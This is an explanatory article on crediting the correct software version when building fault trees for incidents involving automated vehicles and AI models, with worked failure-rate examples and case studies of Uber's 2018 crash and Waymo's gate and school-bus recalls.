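A fault tree built to find the cause of a particular accident should use the failure rate of the version that was running at the time. Engineers may mistakenly use the current version's rate because they can still test that version. With B's rate, the detector and the camera are equally likely causes, and investigators might spend half their effort on cameras, whereas the detector is eight times as likely as the camera with C's rate. If the version that was running had been in service for only two days, it will have almost no record of its own, and the analyst may have to use earlier records, but the result should still be an estimate of that version's rate.

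It is fairer to judge whether the risk was foreseeable by what the evidence available at the time could support than by the figure in the operator's own fault tree. C's complete record of 160 misses is irrelevant because the operator did not have it then. An operator who carried B's rate over on release day would have written down 2 collisions per million demands, although the trial could not exclude 16. If only the written estimate counted, an operator who never tested anything could call every accident unforeseeable.

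The answer also depends on the date. By its 10,000th demand, C had missed 8 obstacles, and a comparison with B would have shown a clear regression. About 1.7 of the 1.8 collisions expected from C come after that point. The record should also include warnings without numbers, such as the doubts some of OpenAI's expert testers had about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o before its release.

To judge a release, the analyst needs the version that introduced the fault, which may be several releases older than the version in the accident. The release decision was sound if the evidence available on release day justified it. Version C had a one in five chance of passing its trial, so the trial was too short, and this would be true even if C had turned out to be excellent. A sound release can also lead to an accident, since even version A is expected to cause 1.5 collisions in its 500,000 demands.

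The current version's failure rate under current conditions is the right one for deciding whether the vehicles should stay on the road. Operators will prefer to discuss this rate because they have usually fixed something by the time they are asked, but an investigator cannot use it to determine what happened before the fix.

An average over versions is suitable for comparing a service with other services or with human drivers. It is a poor guide to the cause of any one collision, because the vehicle involved was running a specific version.

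### Weighing causes when the records leave several open

The analyst does not need to estimate a probability for the collision itself or for anything else the records settle. If the log shows that the backup brake failed, the analyst enters 1 for that basic event. If it also shows clear camera images and a detector that reported an empty road, the cause is known and the failure rates add nothing.

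Records often settle less than that. Suppose the log shows only that the vehicle received no obstacle warning and that the brake failed. Either the detector or the camera could be responsible. If d is the detector's miss probability and c the camera's failure probability, then

P(detector at fault) = d / (d + c)

The brake's probability cancels out because the brake failed in either case. The formula leaves out the tiny chance that the detector and the camera both failed. The last column below also takes into account that the camera passed a self-test just before the collision. The test catches nine in ten camera faults, so the pass cuts the camera's weight from 1 to 0.1.

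| Version in service | Detector at fault | Detector at fault, given a clean self-test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 67% | 95% |
| B | 50% | 91% |
| C | 89% | 99% |

The choice of version matters less when there is good evidence about the event. The self-test, for example, reduces the choice's effect on the answer from 39 percentage points to 8.

The brake's failure probability cancels out only if it is the same when the detector misses an obstacle as when the camera fails. In the earlier heavy rain example, the brake failed on 1 in 10 demands where version A missed an obstacle, but on 1 in 100 demands where the camera failed. The detector would then be at fault in 95% of collisions under version A, not 67%.

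If nobody knows which version was running, the analyst can weight each version by its expected number of collisions. Versions A, B and C account for 1.5, 0.6 and 1.8 of the 3.9 expected collisions, so their probabilities are 38%, 15% and 46%. C is the most likely, although it handled only a fifth of the demands. Across all three versions, the detector is at fault in 74% of the expected collisions. If investigators rule out the camera, C's probability rises to 55%, because C accounts for 1.6 of the 2.9 collisions expected from detector misses.

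A short record limits the precision of these estimates. After 10,000 demands and 8 misses, the 95% interval for C's rate implies that the detector's share of the blame is between 78% and 94%. After 2,500 demands and 2 misses, the range is 50% to 97%.

Starting an investigation because of a failure also introduces a small bias. The record then ends on a failure, so dividing failures by demands overstates the rate on average. For a record that stops at failure number x after n demands, the standard corrected estimate is (x − 1)/(n − 1). If C's record had stopped at its eighth miss, on demand 10,000, the estimate would be about 7 in 10,000 instead of 8. If the record stops at the first failure, the corrected estimate is zero, so an interval is more useful.

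### Identifying the version and replaying the event

The order of work matters, because a routine update can destroy the evidence:

1. Save the logs, the recorded inputs and the complete configuration before the component receives another update.
2. Identify the version from the log of the vehicle or request involved. A release date is only a substitute.
3. Check the state of any rollout on that day, including whether this vehicle had received the new version or a server had sent the request somewhere unusual.
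4. Replay the recorded inputs on the version involved, then on the versions before and after it.
5. Write down what the operator knew on the day of release and on the day of the event, with the failure counts and exposure of each date.
6. Enter 0 or 1 for the basic events that the records settle, and the credited version's rates for the rest.

The replay should start with the version involved in the incident, because its result ought to match what happened. If it does not, the recording may be missing something, such as the component's memory of earlier images, or the fault may lie in the hardware or serving software. With a generative model, the analyst has to run each version many times. Suppose the version involved fails on 12 of 20 runs and its predecessor on 3 of 20. If the two versions were equally likely to fail, a gap that large would arise less than 1% of the time.

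If the old version handles the event correctly in a replay, the analyst can conclude that this collision would not have happened without the update, but not that the update made the component worse overall. In the earlier comparison on 100,000 obstacles, the new version missed 14, and the old one detected 6 of those. The old version would therefore succeed in 43% of replays of the new version's misses, even though it missed more obstacles overall. To judge the update as a whole, the analyst needs the full count of flips.

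The same caution applies to replays on later software. The new version detected 12 of the old version's 20 misses, so it would pass 60% of replays of those misses, but its miss rate was only 30% lower.

With ordinary software, programmers find the release that introduced a bug by repeatedly testing the middle version of the remaining range. This is reliable only if a bug stays once it appears. Retraining can remove a failure in one version and bring it back in a later one, so it is safer to replay the event on every version in the original range.

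A recording is only valid until the replayed version acts differently from the car in the recording. If the recorded car drove on and the replayed version brakes, the remaining images come from positions that the braking car would never have reached. A simulator can generate the missing images, but then the result also depends on the simulator.

In 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and identified an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before. Uber later ran the sensor data through revised software and gave the results to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Uber reported that the new version would have detected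 and correctly classified her about 88 metres away, 4.5 seconds before the impact, and started braking more than 4 seconds before it.

This is good evidence that the revised software would have responded to that pedestrian on that road, but weaker evidence about pedestrians in general, because Uber's engineers knew the details of the crash when they revised the software. It doesn't show whether the March 2018 version was fit for public roads when Uber released it. Replaying the same data on earlier versions could show whether a recent update had introduced the failure, and the test results from before the crash would show what Uber had reason to expect.

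### Version records and retired models

An investigator outside the company depends on what the law makes companies record. UN Regulation 156, which governs vehicle software updates in the European Union, Japan and other countries that use UN approvals, provides for an identification number for the software behind each approved function. An inspector can read this number through the car's diagnostic port. The manufacturer must also keep a register of the software versions that each number covers, with data for checking that nobody has altered them.

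The number alone is not precise enough for a failure record, because it has to change only when an update requires a new or extended approval. A retrained detector could therefore keep its old number. The register is more useful because its check data can distinguish two sets of weights that have the same number.

In the United States, NHTSA's Standing General Order requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles, and the report form has fields for the system's version. Companies may claim the version as confidential, so it is often missing from the public data. The order covers only crashes, so when Waymo's cars began passing stopped school buses without hitting anyone, NHTSA had to ask for the versions separately.

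NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) is a good model for other investigators. For each incident, NHTSA asked Waymo for the version of the driving system in enough detail "to capture software and hardware updates". For each relevant modification, it asked for the versions before and after, the date, the vehicles that received it, and whether and when Waymo withdrew the old version. It also asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the exposure. It defined the system to include software and data off the vehicle.

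The EU's AI Act requires logging for high-risk AI systems, though cars mostly fall under separate vehicle-approval law. Providers and users must keep the logs for at least six months, but for most such systems the Act does not explicitly require each entry to name the version. After a serious incident, a provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes, which protects evidence that routine updates would otherwise overwrite.

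Keeping logs for only six months may not be long enough. NHTSA's latest query about Waymo and school buses, opened in November 2026, concerns incidents going back about a year. Logs from the earliest incidents would already have been deleted under a six-month schedule.

Incidents involving retired models are harder to investigate, because customers can no longer replay them on a hosted model once the provider withdraws it. Anthropic said in November 2025 that it would preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. This makes a later replay possible in principle, but investigators would need Anthropic's help as well as the old prompt, settings and serving software. Three of Anthropic's faults in 2025 were in serving software, so the weights alone would not have reproduced them.

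If the old version is gone but its inputs and outputs were stored, the analyst can estimate its failure rate by having people check a sample of the outputs against the correct answers. Testing its successor is a poor substitute, since the two may fail on different cases. If neither the model nor its outputs are available, the analyst should give a range. For the constructed vehicle, if the miss rate is known only to lie between B's and C's, the detector's share of the blame is between 50% and 89%.

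### Waymo's gate collisions

A Waymo recall shows how a rollout can leave the version uncertain. Waymo filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which concerns driverless cars that hit gates, chains and similar barriers. The recall covers 1,212 vehicles and all versions of Waymo's fifth-generation driving software before the release of 7 November 2024. NHTSA had cited 7 such collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told the agency about 9 more, the last on 11 December 2024, over a month after that release. None caused an injury.

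Waymo finished installing the new release across the fleet on 26 December, so the last collision happened 34 days into a 49-day rollout. The report does not give the car's software version. If the rollout was steady, about 69% of the fleet had the new release by then. The probability that the car was still running the old software depends on how well the fix worked. It is 31% if the new release had no effect on the collision rate and, coincidentally, also about 69% if the release cut that rate by 80%.

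This makes it easy to argue in a circle. An analyst who believes the fix worked will assign the collision to the old software, and the new software's clean record will then appear to confirm the fix. That car's log would show which version it was running.

Waymo's Safety Board also did not decide on the recall until 1 May 2025, four months after the last car had received the update that replaced the affected software. The report says the new release "significantly reduced the likelihood" of these collisions, but gives no exposure for either the old or the new software. The old software also includes many versions, because Waymo released improvements throughout the period. An analyst therefore cannot derive a failure rate for any one version from the sixteen collisions over two years.

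### The school-bus fault and its fix

In the autumn of 2025, some of Waymo's cars drove past school buses that were flashing their red lights or had their stop arms out. Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for such buses. The case raises nearly every question about the credited version. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), also filed by Waymo, describes the cause and gives most of the dates below.

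| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 19 August 2025 | School year begins in Austin, Texas |
| 20 August | Waymo issues the software release that exposed the fault |
| Mid-September | Release reaches most of the fleet |
| 22 September | First event that Waymo later traced to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an evaluation |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to issue a fix outside its normal schedule |
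| 5 to 17 November | Fix reaches all affected cars in stages |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall, for 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A car passes a bus after a wrong answer from a remote assistant |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens a query into whether the fix was adequate |

The software had long included a feature that kept the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and drove it on to clear the road. Neither part had caused this behaviour before, so an investigator who examined only the feature would have found nothing new. The credited version for judging the release is the one from 20 August, although the feature that moved the car was older.

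The release is hard to judge by counting events because it came out one day after Austin's schools opened. Road tests over the summer would have included few stopped school buses, and violations would have become more common in the autumn even without new software. Waymo's engineers found the behaviour in October while analysing an increase in the rate of such events. The recall report does not say whether they replayed any of the events on the software from before August.

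For an accident in the first days of September, an analyst could fairly say that Waymo had little evidence of the fault. By 10 November, Waymo knew the cause and had the fix partly installed. By then NHTSA had also opened an evaluation, following a media report about a bus in Atlanta. In its *ODI Resume* (2025), NHTSA noted that the fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week and called the likelihood of other similar incidents "high". At that pace, the cars covered roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks between the wide release and the end of the fix's rollout.

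### Twelve citations and nineteen violations

Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault, dated from 25 September to 14 November 2025, and reported no collisions. The Austin school district (Austin ISD) counted 19 violations, which its lawyers listed in a letter to Waymo, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025). In one, a car drove past a stopped bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

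The two counts measure different things. A citation is a legal notice, and Waymo counted only those it had linked to one fault. The recall report does not give the locations of the 12 citations, so they may not all be among Austin's 19. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the district's videos from 19 August to 14 November. Violations in the first four weeks may well have involved older software, because the August release had not yet reached most of the fleet.

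Some violations may also have had a different cause. The recall describes cars that stopped, or were stopping, and then drove on. The district's transport director, quoted in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, said that some cars passed without stopping. If he was right, a fault tree needs a separate basic event for these cases, perhaps a failure to recognise the bus or its signals.

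Five of the 19 violations came after Waymo's letter of 5 November about software updates, and the district argued from this that the fix was not working. But the last violation was on 14 November, three days before the fix reached every car. All five therefore happened during the rollout, and the cars involved may have been running either version. The district's claim that the fix had not come quickly enough was better supported.

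The Austin school district asked Waymo to stop driving in the city from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon. This would have removed most encounters with school buses, whatever software version the cars were running. Waymo refused and, when it announced the recall, said it believed the recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By then, Tanya Topka, who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, had also asked Waymo whether it would stop operating at those times, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

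### Violations after the fix

The violations continued after the rollout ended. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the most recent ones to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. By mid-January the district had counted 24 in total. In early December it had lent Waymo seven buses of different makes and a parking lot, where Waymo tested two cars for four hours. The transport director told School Transportation News that two or three more violations followed.

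Such a test can easily miss a rare failure. If a car wrongly passes 1 bus in 100, it has about a 60% chance of handling 50 test encounters without a mistake. A parking lot also lacks the traffic that led the software to classify the cars as being in the way.

The fix may have helped in Austin. The district recorded 19 violations in the 12 weeks to 14 November and 5 in the next 9 weeks, so the weekly rate fell by more than half. If the true rate had not changed, the chance of 5 or fewer of the 24 violations falling in the later period would be about 3%. But that period included the winter holidays. If three of its weeks had no school, that probability rises to about 18%, which is weak evidence of any improvement. Violations per bus encountered would be a much better measure than violations per week, but the number of encounters is not public.

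The cause of the 12 January event lay at least partly outside the car. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car approached a stopped bus from the opposite direction on a wide street in Austin. It was the first vehicle to stop, and it then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was "a school bus with active signals". An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. The account is preliminary, and the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause.

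In a fault tree, this event belongs under its own AND gate:

car passes the bus = car asks for help AND assistant answers wrongly

The November fix was meant to stop the car from driving on just because it would otherwise block a bus, and nothing in its description suggests that it would prevent wrong answers. But the software version still affects this part of the tree, because it determines how often the car asks an assistant. Suppose assistants give a wrong answer 1% of the time, whichever version the car runs. A version that asks at 5% of stopped buses will wrongly pass 5 in 10,000, and a version that asks at 20% will wrongly pass 20 in 10,000. A replay should therefore include the assistant's answer. Running the car's software once with "No" and once with "Yes" would show whether the answer decided the outcome.

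### NHTSA's query and Waymo's reply

NHTSA closed its first evaluation in November 2026 and opened a recall query, RQ26006, into 2,895 vehicles. A recall query examines whether a remedy was adequate and is not a finding that it failed. In the filing, NHTSA says "a majority" of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, when Waymo said the fix was complete. The total count is marked confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

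That majority proves that the violations did not stop, but it says little about whether the fix did its job. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, and the period after the fix lasted almost a year. Some invented rates, in violations per 10,000 stopped buses, show how far this can mislead:

| Cause | Before the fix | After the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Car does not recognise the bus or its signals | 2 | 2 |
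| Car drives on to avoid blocking the bus | 12 | 0 |
| Remote assistant answers wrongly | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 16 | 4 |

If the fix completely removed its target fault, and the cars met 10,000 stopped buses before it and 60,000 after, they would commit 16 violations before the fix and 24 after, so 60% would come after it. If the fix had achieved nothing, 86% would come after it. Knowing only that a majority of violations came after the fix therefore doesn't show whether it worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA will also look at what caused the later incidents. Those causes should be more informative than the counts.

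Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements to vehicle behavior around school buses" and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations is evidence of improvement if the authorities kept issuing them as before. Austin had about one violation every two weeks in December and January, and at that rate 20 school weeks without any would be very unlikely. But citations can miss violations. NHTSA's summary lists eight from the Austin district, which had documented 19 violations by November 2025, and Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference. Most buses in other cities may not have cameras like those on all 519 of Austin's buses.

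NHTSA and Waymo could both be right, because they describe different periods. Most of the incidents after 17 November 2025 may have happened before March 2026, and a later release or a change in remote assistance may have led to the improvement. In that case, a fault tree would use the November version to judge the recall remedy and the current version to judge whether children in Austin are at risk now. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) reports that the query covers cars with the fifth-generation driving system, but that name includes every release from before the fault to the present.

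St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that Waymo also said it would answer NHTSA's questions and welcomed further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. The 2025 recall covered releases from 20 August up to, but not including, the 5 November release. A car that passed a bus in January was running software outside that range, so NHTSA has to establish whether the old fault remained or a different one caused the same behaviour.
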